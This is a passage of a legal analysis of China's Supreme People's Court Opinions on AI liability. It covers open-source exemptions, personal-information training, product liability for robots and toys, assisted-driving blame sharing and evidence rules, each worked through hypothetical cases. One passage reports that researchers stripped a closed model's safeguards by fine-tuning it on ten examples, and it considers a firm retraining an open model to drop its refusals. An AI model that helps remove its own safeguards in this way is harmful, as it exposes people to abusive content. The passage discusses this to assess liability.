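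A complete set of model weights fits this wording less well. Weights are numbers rather than code, and a finished model is more than "some" of the modules needed to build one. The court refers to open-source *large models* in Article 2, so its narrower wording here may be deliberate. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a Chinese research report, notes serious disagreement even over the definition of open-source AI, and says that large models develop differently from traditional software. On a literal reading, a laboratory that releases a whole model can ask only for the "appropriate" exemption in the first part. A broader reading would treat the model as one component of the apps that others build. The literal reading seems better, because a finished model can produce defamatory text with hardly any further work, while a face-recognition module does nothing until somebody builds a product around it.

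Many laboratories give away a model's weights and also sell access to the same model on their own servers. Suppose both versions produce the same false story about Su. The laboratory collects a fee for the paid version, receives each request and can filter the answer, so neither of the drafters' reasons applies. It is an ordinary provider and has to respond to Su's notice. It can do none of this for a copy on a stranger's computer, so its claim to an exemption there is much stronger. A company that gives its model away to attract customers to its cloud business falls between the two. It profits from the release, though not from the licence itself, and a judge could fairly take that into account.

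Developers could also abuse the disclosure condition. Suppose a developer releases a free module that clones any voice from three seconds of sound, and the documentation warns that criminals could use it for fraud. A grandmother then sends 50,000 yuan to a caller who sounds like her grandson. The developer meets every condition on a literal reading, but the grandmother never saw the warning, which helps only engineers who want to add a safeguard.

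The word "may" allows a judge to refuse the exemption here. The judge should ask whether an honest company using the module could control the danger, and whether the developer could cheaply have reduced it, for example by adding an inaudible marker that identifies the voice as synthetic. A developer who knows that the module is mainly useful for fraud should not escape liability by disclosing this.

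Finally, suppose a firm downloads an open model built not to make sexual images of real people, retrains it to make them, and sells the result. The firm is plainly at fault. The court tells judges to assess the liability of later developers too, but it offers the exemption only to those who develop or provide open-source software, so the firm cannot claim it for a closed product.

The original laboratory has a good excuse, but it cannot claim that this was unforeseeable. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on ten examples for less than 20 US cents. OpenAI could at least inspect the examples its customers uploaded. A laboratory that releases its weights has to take precautions beforehand, such as leaving sexual images out of the training data so that the model is less able to produce them even if someone removes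 its refusals. If other laboratories commonly take such a precaution and the original laboratory did not, a judge should reduce its exemption.

### Is the boundary clear enough?

Xiao Youdan, the Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher, told 安 that the rule clarifies a previously blurred boundary. Fang finds the Opinions hard to apply on this point and has the better case, because a laboratory that releases a whole model cannot tell from the text which half of the rule covers it. It is also unclear whether the rule applies beyond intellectual property. Its wording covers liability in "cases involving open-source software" generally, which could include Su's claim, but a judge might limit it to intellectual property because the court placed it in the part on that subject.

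You Yunting found a more practical problem when he checked the licences of four popular Chinese models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The licences for DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 contain short disclaimers but don't describe the models' functions or safety risks. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which is longer and has more disclaimers but doesn't describe the risks peculiar to AI either. He thinks developers keep licences short to attract users and save their customers' lawyers trouble. He expects the companies to revise the licences, and recommends adding the model's intended uses, known limits, security risks, forbidden uses and a way to report flaws.

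These additions would be sensible, but the court requires only a *public* explanation and does not say that it must be in the licence. A page published with the model could also meet the requirement. DeepSeek, for example, published safety tests of R1 with its 2025 paper in *Nature*. A judge should therefore look at everything the developer published and ask whether an engineer deciding to use the model would have found the relevant warning.

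### Training on public personal information

Su's name was in the supplier's collection because Chinese courts publish many of their judgments. Under Article 6, a developer generally does not infringe a person's rights by training on personal information that the person has published or that is otherwise lawfully public, if the developer stays within a reasonable scope and the person has not expressly refused. If the use has a major effect on the person's rights and interests, the developer must get consent as the law requires. Sun points out that these conditions were already in Article 27 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which the court is applying to model training.

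"Reasonable scope" has long been difficult for judges, 人民法院报 reports, and a member of the court's judicial committee wanted a clearer rule that would make both AI companies and courts more careful. In Article 6, the court tells judges to consider:

- whether the use is necessary and appropriate for the purpose and the model's functions;
- the type of information, how sensitive it is and how its use could affect the person;
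- the setting in which the person published it and the uses they could reasonably have expected.

A laboratory that trains a model on millions of judgments to learn legal language has little need for the parties' names and could replace them with placeholders. A model for checking tenants does need names, but people can lose their homes because of its answers, so the consent requirement should apply. Few people with a real eviction on record would consent, so a judge who applied the requirement strictly would make it nearly impossible to train such a model on named court records. Landlords would then lose some accurate warnings along with the false ones.

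An AI company also should not be able to use Article 6 to justify cloning a narrator such as Yin by arguing that a published audiobook is public information. Article 6 concerns only rights in personal information, and Article 4 separately requires consent for a recognisable imitation of a voice. A company that uses thousands of audiobooks to train a model to transcribe speech has a much better argument, because its model doesn't imitate anyone.

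The right to refuse is hard to use. Su cannot write to developers he has never heard of, and he does not control the court's website. Someone with a personal website can post a notice against AI training, and a developer that ignores a clear notice should not be able to rely on Article 6. If the refusal arrives after training, the developer may be unable to reliably remove the information from the model. Under Article 47 of the Personal Information Protection Law, a company that cannot technically delete information must stop using it except for storage and security. Read literally, this could require the company to shut down a whole model for one person. A judge is more likely to order the company to filter the information out of the model's answers and leave it out of the next round of training.

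### Presumed fault for personal information

The presumption of fault for companies that handle personal information comes from Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law and also applies to model training.

Article 6 and Article 69 apply to different steps of the claim. The judge first decides whether the training infringed rights in personal information. If the developer stayed within the limits of Article 6, the training generally did not infringe them, and the presumption of fault under Article 69 does not apply. If the developer exceeded those limits, for example by ignoring an express refusal, the judge presumes that it was at fault unless it proves otherwise. The court does not specify in Article 6 who must prove that the scope was reasonable. It would be fair to place this burden on the developer, which chose the purpose and knows what data it used.

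Su would therefore do better to sue over his personal information than over his reputation, because a reputation claim would require him to prove carelessness. He can also rely on Article 8 of the same law, which requires companies to avoid harming people through inaccurate information. The data supplier could defend itself by showing it compared dates of birth or identity numbers before merging records. If it matched the men by name alone, it will almost certainly lose. The laboratory that trained the general model never handled Su's information, so the presumption does not apply to it.

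### What contracts between suppliers can do

Companies in a supply chain usually agree in advance who will pay for mistakes. Under Article 465 of the Civil Code, however, a contract generally binds only the parties to it. Su signed nothing with the data supplier or the adapting company, so he can ignore any clause in which they exclude their liability. Article 20 of the Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for companies that jointly decide how to use personal information. They must agree on their respective duties, but the individual can still turn to any of them, and they are jointly and severally liable for harm.

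Contracts can still determine who ultimately bears the loss. Suppose the companies in Su's case acted separately, and the judge assigns 50 per cent of the 80,000 yuan to the data supplier, 30 per cent to the provider and 20 per cent to the adapting company. The adapting company has promised to cover all claims against the provider. The data supplier has promised to cover the adapting company's losses from inaccurate records, up to 10,000 yuan.

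| | Owes Su | Bears in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | 40,000 yuan | 50,000 yuan |
| Adapting company | 16,000 yuan | 30,000 yuan |
| Provider | 24,000 yuan | 0 |

Su receives the same 80,000 yuan with or without these promises, as long as all three companies can pay. If the adapting company goes bankrupt, he loses its 16,000 yuan, and the provider has to bear its own 24,000 yuan because the adapting company can't keep its promise to cover it.

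The 10,000 yuan limit might not be enforceable either. Under Article 506 of the Civil Code, a clause is void if it excludes liability for personal injury, or for property loss that a party caused intentionally or through gross negligence. If the data supplier knew it had merged different people's records and sold them anyway, the adapting company would have a good argument for recovering its full 40,000 yuan.

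The companies in Yin's case could have used a similar arrangement. If the media company had guaranteed in its contract that Yin had agreed to the cloning, the software company could probably have recovered its share of the 250,000 yuan from the media company. Yin could still have sued the software company.

An open-source licence works in the same way. If a company builds a product on a free model and has to compensate a victim, the licence's disclaimer will usually stop it from recovering the money from the model's developer. The victim never accepted the licence, so they can still sue the developer. Only the court's open-source rule can defeat that claim. Developers who have relied on a two-paragraph licence therefore now have a reason to describe their models' risks as well.

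## AI products and vehicles

When an AI system is a product and has a defect, liability does not depend on fault, which is the default rule under Article 3 of the Opinions. Under Article 1202 of the Civil Code, the manufacturer must pay for the harm the defect causes. Unlike the companies that handled Mr Su's records, it cannot escape liability by proving that it was careful.

Suppose Mr Hu buys a household robot that carries things around his flat and learns the quickest routes. After four months it has learned to cut the corner by the kitchen door, where it catches a chair leg and spills boiling water on his foot. The burn costs him 90,000 yuan. The manufacturer tested the robot for two years and followed usual industry practice, so a claim based on fault would probably fail. Under product liability, Hu only has to show that the robot had a defect and that the defect caused the burn.

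### What counts as an AI product and a defect

The Product Quality Law defines a product as something processed or manufactured for sale. It is unclear whether software qualifies, because companies often rent out access to a program instead of selling copies. The court gave judges a narrower idea of an AI product. As Sun describes it, the product must have a physical object as its carrier.

Hu's robot is clearly a product. Under the Product Quality Law, a product has a defect if it is unreasonably dangerous to people or to other property, or if it fails a national or industry safety standard. According to Sun, judges should assess an AI product's danger by factors such as its nature and purpose, its capacity to learn by itself, and how far the user controls it.

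How much safety a buyer can expect depends on what the product is for. A robot that carries boiling water around old people's homes has to cope with chairs in odd places, while a warehouse robot that works behind a fence may not have to.

The robot's capacity to learn matters because the Product Quality Law exempts a manufacturer from liability if the defect did not exist when it put the product into circulation. The robot's maker could argue that it took corners widely when it left the factory and learned to take them tightly in Hu's kitchen. A judge should reject this argument because the robot could already learn unsafe shortcuts when it was sold, and the maker could have set a minimum distance from furniture that learning could not override.

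The amount of control a user had over a product can help either the manufacturer's case or the user's. The manufacturer could fairly blame Hu's grandson if he had switched off the speed limit to race the robot down the corridor. But Hu would have a stronger claim if he could not see or change what the robot had learned, because he then had to rely on the manufacturer for his safety.

The Product Quality Law also excuses a manufacturer if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could become too generous for AI, because manufacturers can often say that nobody could have predicted what a learning system would do. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, the product liability article that opposed a separate open-source defence, proposes limiting this defence according to the AI's risk and requiring manufacturers to keep monitoring their products after sale. It also proposes that judges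 consider updates, the product's description and the influence of other products when deciding whether a product is defective.

Existing law already partly does this. Under Article 1206 of the Civil Code, manufacturers and sellers that discover a defect after the sale must act in time, for example by warning customers or recalling the product, and they are liable for any additional harm if they don't. If three other owners had reported the same shortcut in the summer, Hu would have a good second argument, that the company knew about the defect and failed to act. The company could have corrected a connected robot overnight with an update. Updates are much cheaper than recalls, so delay is harder to excuse. Article 1207 also allows punitive damages if a company knowingly sells a defective product, or fails to act on a defect it has discovered, and someone dies or suffers serious damage to their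 health.

### Claims against the manufacturer and the seller

Under Article 1203 of the Civil Code, Hu can claim his 90,000 yuan from either the manufacturer or the shop that sold him the robot, without having to work out which of them caused the defect. Whichever one pays can recover the money from the other if the other caused the defect. For example, if the manufacturer pays but the shop caused the defect by fitting the wrong wheels, the manufacturer can recover the money from the shop.

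This helps most when the manufacturer is abroad or bankrupt. Hu also avoids an argument about the robot's software. The manufacturer sold the robot as one machine and is responsible to Hu for all of it, even if it rented the language model from one company and bought the navigation system from another.

### A robot, a toy and a cloud assistant

The physical-carrier test is easy to apply to Hu's robot but harder to apply to a talking toy. Suppose a company sells a plush rabbit for 300 yuan. The rabbit contains a microphone, a loudspeaker and a wireless chip, and a language model on a remote server generates everything it says. A five-year-old asks for a game, and the rabbit suggests pushing a hairpin into a wall socket.

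A judge should treat the rabbit and its speech together as a product, even though the manufacturer could argue that the rabbit itself works perfectly and the dangerous sentence came from an information service. The parents bought a talking rabbit, and the manufacturer chose the model that generates its speech. A toy that suggests playing with sockets is unreasonably dangerous. The toy's purpose also counts against the company, since a five-year-old cannot be expected to question a rabbit's advice.

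Liability could differ if the child's older sister got the same suggestion from the same model through a phone app. The app has no physical carrier of its own. The phone is a physical product, but its manufacturer neither wrote the app nor chose the model. On Sun's account the app is a service, so the family would have to prove that its provider was careless if the sister were burned. They would not have to prove fault if the younger child suffered the same injury. In Liang's case, the Hangzhou court also declined to treat a general chatbot as a product.

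*人工智能产品责任的立法更新* avoids this result by rejecting tangibility as the test. It argues that the information an AI produces can itself be a product and that courts should separate products from services by type. Software with a narrow, testable function would then count as a product, including the prescription tool that gave Ms Gao's doctor the wrong dose. Judges would find it difficult to classify general assistants, because the same assistant can answer a question about doses and write a poem.

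Gao may not need that reform. Article 1223 of the Civil Code lets patients claim compensation from either the manufacturer or the hospital for harm caused by a defective medical device, and Chinese regulations can treat software as a medical device. If the prescription tool is registered as one, the article gives her a basis to claim without proving fault, and a judge should not use the Opinions' narrower concept of an AI product to deny her that claim.

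### The European alternative

The European Union, by contrast, expressly includes software in the definition of a product in its revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853). According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. A company that develops an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects volunteers much as the Chinese court's open-source rule does.

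The directive entered into force in December 2024, but its rules apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt their national laws. The old directive of 1985 therefore still governed in the first days of December 2026, and it will continue to govern products placed on the market by that date. If a country misses the deadline, victims there will not be able to sue a private party on the basis of the new directive on its own, because a directive binds states.

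| | China, on Sun's account of the Opinions | EU, under the revised directive |
|---|---|---|
| Household robot | Product | Product |
| Talking toy | Probably a product | Product |
| Cloud-only assistant | Service; the victim must prove fault | Software is a product, but the victim must show that it was defective |
| False story about Ms Lin | Fault liability | Not a kind of harm that the directive covers |

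The difference is smaller than the table may suggest. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of private data. It does not cover reputation or pure economic loss, so Lin and Liang could not use it. Under the recitals, information, unlike software, is also not a product. The provider of a cloud assistant would surely argue that a wrong answer is only information, like a misprint in a book. The better reply is that the victim is complaining about the program that generated the answer, though courts have yet to test this.

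The directive is clearer than Chinese law on learning and updates. Judges must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a defect arose later if it came from software or updates under the manufacturer's control. Hu's case would be easier to make in Europe on this point.

The European approach is fairer to people with physical injuries, because their injuries are the same whether or not the faulty software was part of a physical product. But it also exposes small software companies to claims for accidents they could not have prevented, which the Chinese court wanted to avoid. China's legislature could limit that exposure by extending product liability only to software that performs a safety function.

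### Driver assistance and automated driving

For vehicles, the difficult question is how to combine product liability with the driver's own responsibility. The answer depends on what the car can do. Engineers number the levels of automation from 0 to 5, and the important boundary for liability lies between 2 and 3:

- **Level 2, driver assistance.** The car can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road the whole time.
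- **Level 3, conditional automation.** The system drives under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when it asks.
- **Level 4, high automation.** Within its permitted area or conditions, the car needs no one ready to take over.

A mandatory national standard for driver assistance, GB 47955-2026, makes the same distinction. It defines these systems as helping a driver who continuously observes the traffic and controls the vehicle, according to 刘 in the business newspaper 每日经济新闻. The standard takes effect on 1 January 2027. A car covered by the standard that fails its safety requirements would be defective under the Product Quality Law.

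In February 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued five guiding cases on road safety crimes, which other courts are supposed to follow in similar cases. In one, the dangerous driving case of a man the court calls Wang Mouqun, the court held that a driver-assistance system cannot replace the driver. Someone who switches it on is still driving and must still ensure safety. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) says drivers keep "full responsibility" for safe driving.

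Wang's case is a criminal one, so it does not settle who pays an injured person. A driver can be fully responsible for watching the road while a manufacturer is responsible for a defect in the same car. The case mainly prevents drivers from using the defence that the car was driving. 人民法院报 explains that drivers can also face prosecution under Article 20 of the Opinions if they use a privately fitted device to evade the assistance system's monitoring and cause an accident that amounts to a crime.

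### Ordinary traffic liability comes first

The court starts from ordinary road accident law for both assisted and automated cars. Under Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, the compulsory insurer pays first, up to its limit. If two cars collide, their drivers bear the remaining loss according to fault. If a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, the car's side normally bears all the remaining loss, or less if the victim was at fault. The car's side can owe up to 10 per cent even if it was not at fault.

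A victim can also bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer or the seller if a defect in the vehicle caused the accident, and the court tells judges to support such claims. The court's judicial interpretation on traffic accidents has contained the same rule for defective vehicles since 2012. The Opinions confirm that it also covers defects in driving software.

Proving a defect is difficult because a driver-assistance system can fail without being defective. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, describe a Taizhou Intermediate People's Court case about automatic emergency braking. The system could not detect certain targets in some situations, and the user manual clearly warned of this. The court held that a technical limit disclosed in this way was not an unreasonable danger, so the system had no defect.

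That makes sense when the driver is the claimant and all such systems share the limit. It makes less sense for a cyclist, who never saw the manual and cannot choose which cars drive behind her. A judge should ask whether a competent manufacturer could have removed the danger at reasonable cost, as well as whether the manual mentioned it. Otherwise, manufacturers could have almost any defect treated as a disclosed limit by adding it to the manual.

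### Sharing the loss between driver and manufacturer

Most current cases concern driver assistance, 央视新闻 reports, and the court added a specific rule for them. If a vehicle defect and the driver's fault together cause the same harm, the victim can claim from both the driver and the manufacturer or seller in one lawsuit under Article 1172 of the Civil Code and related provisions.

Suppose Ms Bai is driving with driver assistance on and reading a message. Mr Hou is cycling ahead of her, towing a trailer. The system mistakes the trailer for a road sign and does not brake, and the car hits him. His losses come to 1.2 million yuan, of which Bai's compulsory insurance pays 200,000. A judge finds that the mistake was a defect, since comparable cars recognise trailers. An attentive driver would have stopped in time, and so would a car without the defect.

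Article 1172, under which each defendant owes only its own share, suits this accident because neither cause would have been enough without the other. If the judge puts Bai's share of the remaining million at 60 per cent and the manufacturer's at 40, they owe the following:

| | Bai | Manufacturer or seller |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of 60 and 40 per cent | 600,000 yuan | 400,000 yuan |
| Shares cannot be determined | 500,000 yuan | 500,000 yuan |

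Hou can claim 400,000 yuan in total from either the manufacturer or the seller, and the two then settle it between themselves under Article 1203.

Fang describes the rule as dividing liability by the fault of the driver and the product, which is slightly imprecise because the manufacturer is liable for a defect even without fault. The judge has to compare how much each cause contributed, which is hard when one is a driver reading a message and the other is software. If the judge cannot determine the shares, liability is split equally. This does not help a victim who cannot prove a defect. The manufacturer owes nothing if Hou shows only that the system might have misread the trailer.

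If Bai has no further insurance and no savings, Hou receives only 400,000 yuan of the remaining million. If she is well insured, he might do better to sue her alone. He could argue that under Article 76 her side owes a cyclist the whole sum, as it would if her brakes had failed, and that it is up to her to recover the manufacturer's part. The rule about suing both defendants does not clearly bar this argument.

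In some accidents, each cause would have been enough by itself. If Bai had been asleep and the brakes had also failed completely, she would not have braked and braking would not have helped. Article 1171 of the Civil Code makes the parties jointly and severally liable in such cases, so Hou could claim the whole million from the manufacturer.

Bai may have her own claim. If she broke her wrist and lost 50,000 yuan, under the same shares she would recover 20,000 from the manufacturer and bear the other 30,000 because of her own fault.

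### Cars that drive themselves

The rule on shared causes mentions only cars with driver assistance. There may be nobody in a Level 4 taxi whose inattention a judge could compare with a defect. Article 76 still works if the taxi hits a cyclist, because the car's side owes compensation and the company running the taxi can pay. It works less well if the taxi hits another car, because liability between cars depends on fault and the law developed with human drivers in mind. A judge could then ask whether the operator maintained and supervised the taxi properly, or turn to product liability.

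Under Shenzhen's 2022 rules for self-driving cars, if a fully automated car without a driver is responsible for an accident, its owner or manager pays the victim. If a defect caused the accident, the owner or manager can then recover the money from the manufacturer or seller. The victim therefore knows whom to sue from the start and does not need to understand the software.

Liability is harder to assign at Level 3 because control passes between the system and the driver. Liu reports that Ji Xuehong, who directs a car industry research centre at North China University of Technology, expects responsibility to extend from the driver to carmakers and system suppliers as Level 3 and 4 cars become more common. Ji adds that a carmaker could use vehicle data to show that a driver failed to take over or used the system outside its permitted conditions.

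A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would add a chapter on automated cars. If a car breaks a traffic rule while its automated driving function is on, its manufacturer or importer would be responsible for the violation. If the function is off, or if the car has only driver assistance, the ordinary rules would apply. Bai's Level 2 system counts as driver assistance, so she would still be responsible for a speeding ticket.

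The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress gave the draft its first reading on 25 August 2026. That is the latest stage reported, so the draft was very probably not yet law in early December.

The reported provision covers penalties for traffic violations and does not specify who compensates a victim. It would probably still affect compensation, because judges usually start from the police report on an accident. If the police hold the manufacturer responsible for running a red light, the manufacturer will find it hard to blame the person in the driver's seat. The provision could also give manufacturers a reason to make the system switch itself off early, so the law would need a clear rule on who is responsible in the seconds around a handover.

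### Selling assistance as self-driving

Drivers like Bai may read messages while driving because an advertisement persuaded them that they could. Under the court's rules, as translated in Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026), manufacturers and sellers can be liable to consumers for "false or misleading representations" about a vehicle's automation level, intelligence, performance or intended use.

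A car company that calls a Level 2 system "self-driving" is an easy case. Carmakers more often use vaguer terms, such as "high-level smart driving" and "quasi-L3", which Liu mentions. Zhang Ning, a vice-president of the robotaxi company Pony.ai, told the same newspaper that "smart driving" is a loose term and that nothing below Level 3 should be called "automated driving". He has an interest in the distinction because his company sells the more advanced kind, but he is right, since "quasi-L3" implies a middle ground between cars that are safe to stop watching and cars that aren't, and there is none.

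A judge should consider the overall impression the advertising gives. If a video shows a driver eating with both hands while the car changes lanes, small print about staying alert does little to correct that impression. An ambitious name alone is weaker evidence if the company demonstrates the system with a driver watching the road and states its limits plainly.

If the advertising amounts to fraud, a car buyer can claim the same punitive damages as the woman who bought the face cream. Suppose Bai paid 200,000 yuan for the car, including 10,000 for a "quasi-L3" package. Damages of three times the price would be 600,000 yuan if the judge bases them on the whole car and 30,000 if the judge bases them on the package alone. The smaller sum seems fairer if the rest of the car is as described, though a manufacturer could easily afford it. If the company was merely careless in its wording, Bai would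 have to rely on ordinary claims, such as one for the money she overpaid.

Hou bought nothing, so he cannot use the advertising rule. The advertisement can still help him show a defect, because a system becomes more dangerous when its seller encourages drivers to stop watching the road. It also weakens the manufacturer's argument that the manual disclosed the system's limits. It could reduce Bai's share a little, perhaps from 60 per cent to 50, but not to nothing, because after Wang's case a driver can hardly claim that a video released her from the duty to look at the road.

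### The system that hands back control one second before impact

Chinese drivers have long complained about assistance systems that switch themselves off just before a crash so that the manufacturer can say the human was in control. The headline of 刘's report says this "dumping of blame" is now history, but the article says only that the Opinions may make it so. The article's more cautious wording is better because the court issued no rule about when a system may switch off, and a late handover does not by itself prove a defect.

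Suppose Bai's car is travelling on a motorway at 108 kilometres an hour, or 30 metres a second, when the system hands back control one second before the car hits a stationary lorry. Most people need about a second to react, and the car then needs more than 50 metres to stop, so no driver could stop in time. The handover makes no practical difference to the accident, and the judge should look at what happened before it.

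If the lorry was visible from 180 metres, Bai had six seconds to see it. She had to watch the road throughout, so she was at fault whether the system switched off one second before the crash or stayed on. If the system should have recognised the lorry in good weather, the car also had a defect, and the judge would divide the loss under Article 1172. The manufacturer cannot avoid its share by pointing out that the system was off at impact, since a defect four seconds earlier can still cause the crash. American regulators similarly require carmakers to report certain crashes if driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before.

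Bai has a much better case if the road was clear and the system suddenly steered toward the barrier before handing back control. Even an attentive driver could not have corrected this in one second, so Bai's inattention would not have caused the crash. If the steering error was a defect, the manufacturer should bear the whole loss, though Bai might first have to pay the motorcyclist she hit on the way.

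A Level 3 car can be defective because of how it hands control back to the driver. The manufacturer has told the driver that she may look away, so she needs time to look up, understand the situation and act. Under a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping, drivers normally have at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. A manufacturer whose system gives one second has promised something it cannot safely deliver, unless the danger appeared so suddenly that no system could have given more.

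The press has also overstated the rule on sharing, under which the manufacturer shares the loss only if somebody establishes a defect. The presenter in the 央视新闻 interview with Shen Weixing introduced it as if the driver, the manufacturer and the seller all paid whenever a car with driver assistance had an accident. Both the broadcaster and Fang call the rule "human-machine sharing", although the machine pays nothing. In the last-second handover, establishing a defect will usually depend on the car's event records, which a court can order the manufacturer to produce. If the records show that the system stopped detecting the lane six seconds before the crash and gave no warning, the manufacturer will have trouble blaming Bai for what happened in the final second.

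## Who must produce the evidence

The manufacturer holds the event records that might shift some of the blame from Ms Bai, and most people who sue over AI have a similar problem. 程 calls unequal access to evidence the biggest difficulty in AI disputes, because developers have the algorithms, platforms have the operating data, and victims often have nothing. Under the Civil Procedure Law, each party must supply evidence for its own claims, and judges generally accept a disputed fact only if it is highly probable. A victim who has to prove fault must therefore use records she has never seen to show that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm.

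Only a statute can create a presumption of fault, so the Supreme People's Court cannot impose one. Articles 17 to 19 of its Opinions instead cover fact-finding, evidence and the misuse of AI in litigation. The Court also has special evidence rules for copyright and vehicle data.

### Burden, disclosure and inference

These rules use three different tools:

- **Shifting the burden of proof** changes who loses when the evidence leaves a fact unclear.
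- **Ordering disclosure** makes a party hand over what it has, but the other side still has to prove its case.
- **Drawing an adverse inference** means accepting what one side says about evidence that the other side is withholding.

Suppose Mr Hou, the cyclist Bai's car hit, claims that the driving system was defective. The table shows how he would fare on that point under each tool alone.

| | Burden shifted to the manufacturer | Disclosure order | Adverse inference |
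|---|---|---|---|
| Records show a defect | Hou wins | Hou wins | Not needed |
| Complete records leave the cause unclear | Hou wins | Hou loses | Not available, so Hou loses |
| Manufacturer refuses without good reason | Hou wins | Hou still has no proof | Judge may accept Hou's account of the records |

The rules let a court draw an adverse inference from withheld evidence. According to 程, if a party holds documents or electronic data and refuses without good reason to submit them, the court may accept the other side's assertion that they are unfavourable to that party. Sun puts it more strongly, writing that the court can presume the other side's claim to be established.

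Cheng's narrower version is closer to the court's 2019 provisions on civil evidence, which already contained nearly the same rule. Under that version, the judge may accept that the missing records would show the system mistaking Hou's trailer for a road sign. Hou would still have to prove that this was a defect and how much his injuries cost him.

Sun explains that the court may also collect evidence itself or order its preservation when a party cannot collect it for objective reasons. This helps Hou obtain the records, but he still bears the burden of proof.

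### Training records in copyright cases

The court requires the most evidence from developers in copyright cases. A rights holder who sues a developer or provider must first submit evidence that the AI generated the disputed content and that the content is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then prove where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model operates. If necessary, it must support its account with scientific theory. Meng reports that Li Jian, the head of the intellectual property division, justified this by saying the technology is so complex and opaque that no one else can obtain the evidence.

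Chinese courts usually ask a copyright claimant to show that the defendant had access to the earlier work. Ms Qiao, whose fox in a diving helmet appeared on a café's menus, cannot prove that a laboratory scanned her book. Under the new rule, she can start by submitting her book, the generated picture and a record of the request. The laboratory could answer by searching its training data for near-copies of her drawings and letting an independent expert repeat the search, but a statement that it used "public data" should not be enough.

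Zhao writes that a developer "may be required to produce evidence", which sounds like a duty to disclose. Li Jian's explanation sounds more like a shift in the burden of proof, because the developer has to prove the facts behind its own defence. The difference would decide the case if the laboratory had lost half its training records when it changed servers. If the laboratory only had to disclose its records, Qiao would still have to persuade the judge that her book was in the missing half, but if it had the burden of proof, its defence would fail. Li Jian's version is better, since a party that relies on a fact ordinarily has to prove it.

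Even with this shift, Qiao still has to prove similarity, and a judge cannot determine from the training records whether training on her book was lawful. The rule on training records also names only developers, so it does not require an app company that rents its model to produce those records, which the company never had.

### Vehicle event records

To find the cause of a road accident, judges may require manufacturers, sellers, operators or others who control the data to supply "true and complete" event records of automated or assisted driving, 刘 reports in 每日经济新闻. The order must be limited to what is necessary for the case.

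Judges will have to ask for the right records. The ordinary event data recorder in a Chinese car stores only about the last five seconds before an impact. If Bai's system stopped detecting the lane six seconds before the crash, the recorder would not show it. The judge should also ask for the assistance system's log of what the cameras detected, which warnings the system gave and when it switched off. Records of Bai's trips from the previous month are probably unnecessary, but reports of the same error in other cars could show that the manufacturer knew about the defect.

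Ji Xuehong, the car industry researcher, would go further and put more of the burden of proof on the better-informed side. The best argument for this is that the manufacturer decides what the car records. Under a disclosure rule, a company that records very little can hand over everything it has and still leave Hou without a case. But a full shift would make manufacturers pay for crashes caused by a patch of ice that no sensor recorded. A sensible compromise would shift the burden only when the car lacks data that comparable cars record.

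### Technical help for judges

A log is of little use to a judge who cannot read it. Under Article 17, judges must guide the parties to submit their evidence promptly and completely. On technical questions, 人民法院报 reports, they must also make full use of four kinds of helper, who have different roles under existing procedural law:

- **Lay assessors** are citizens who sit with the judges and vote on the facts. A court could choose one who works as a software engineer.
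- **Appraisers** give a formal expert opinion, which the parties can challenge.
- **Expert assistants** speak for the party that brings them, and the court treats what they say as that party's own statement.
- **Technical investigators** help the judge understand the technology and question the parties about it.

The duty to guide the parties helps people without lawyers most. If Ms Lin brings only a screenshot of the chatbot's story about her prison sentence, the judge should explain that she also needs proof that someone else read it, and that she can ask for the company's log. The judge cannot make her case for her, and the duty does not change who has to prove what.

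Technical investigators are useful but raise a fairness problem. In intellectual property cases, their written opinions to the judges are not public, so a party may lose because of a mistake it never had a chance to correct. The judge should openly question both sides about any point that could decide the case.

### An answer that nobody can reproduce

Suppose the shop manager has deleted his conversation with the chatbot and has only a screenshot of the story about Lin. Lin asks the chatbot the same question 20 times, and it never mentions prison. The app company says that its system never produced the story and that the manager may have forged the screenshot.

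Her failure to reproduce the false story proves little. If the story appears in one answer out of 20, the chance of missing it in 20 independent attempts is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. She would need about 60 attempts to bring that below 5 per cent, and if the company had since changed the model or blocked the story, she would not find it even in 1,000. The wording of the question matters too. When the Beijing Internet Court (北京互联网法院) tested Stable Diffusion in the case about the portrait of a girl at dusk, changing a single prompt or setting produced a different picture.

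Sun explains that when a party uses AI output as evidence, judges should consider how the prompts affected the output and whether repeated tests give consistent results. That is a good test when a party offers a chatbot's answer as proof that the answer is true. Lin is trying to prove only that the chatbot gave the answer once, so a judge should not hold it against her if the chatbot answers differently in later tests.

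Between them, Lin and the companies could have the following evidence:

| Lin can save | The app company may hold | The laboratory may hold |
|---|---|---|
| The screenshot, in the original file on the manager's phone | The manager's conversation, with its time and account | The version of the model in use that day |
| The exact question, the date and the app's version | Instructions and settings that the app sent with the question | Training data and records |
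| The message in which he forwarded the story, and the names of people who read it | Web pages the app retrieved before answering | Tests for invented accusations |
| Her complaint and any reply | Filter settings, earlier complaints and later changes | Reports of similar errors from other customers |
| Recordings of her own tests, including the ones that found nothing | Its own test results | |

Lin should ask the manager to show the original file to a notary, or at least record himself opening it. She could also store a digital fingerprint of the file on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. The fingerprint would prove only that the file hasn't changed since then, so judges must also check whether the data was genuine before it went onto the blockchain, as Sun notes. The forwarded message is stronger evidence, because the manager sent it before there was any lawsuit and so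 had less reason to forge it.

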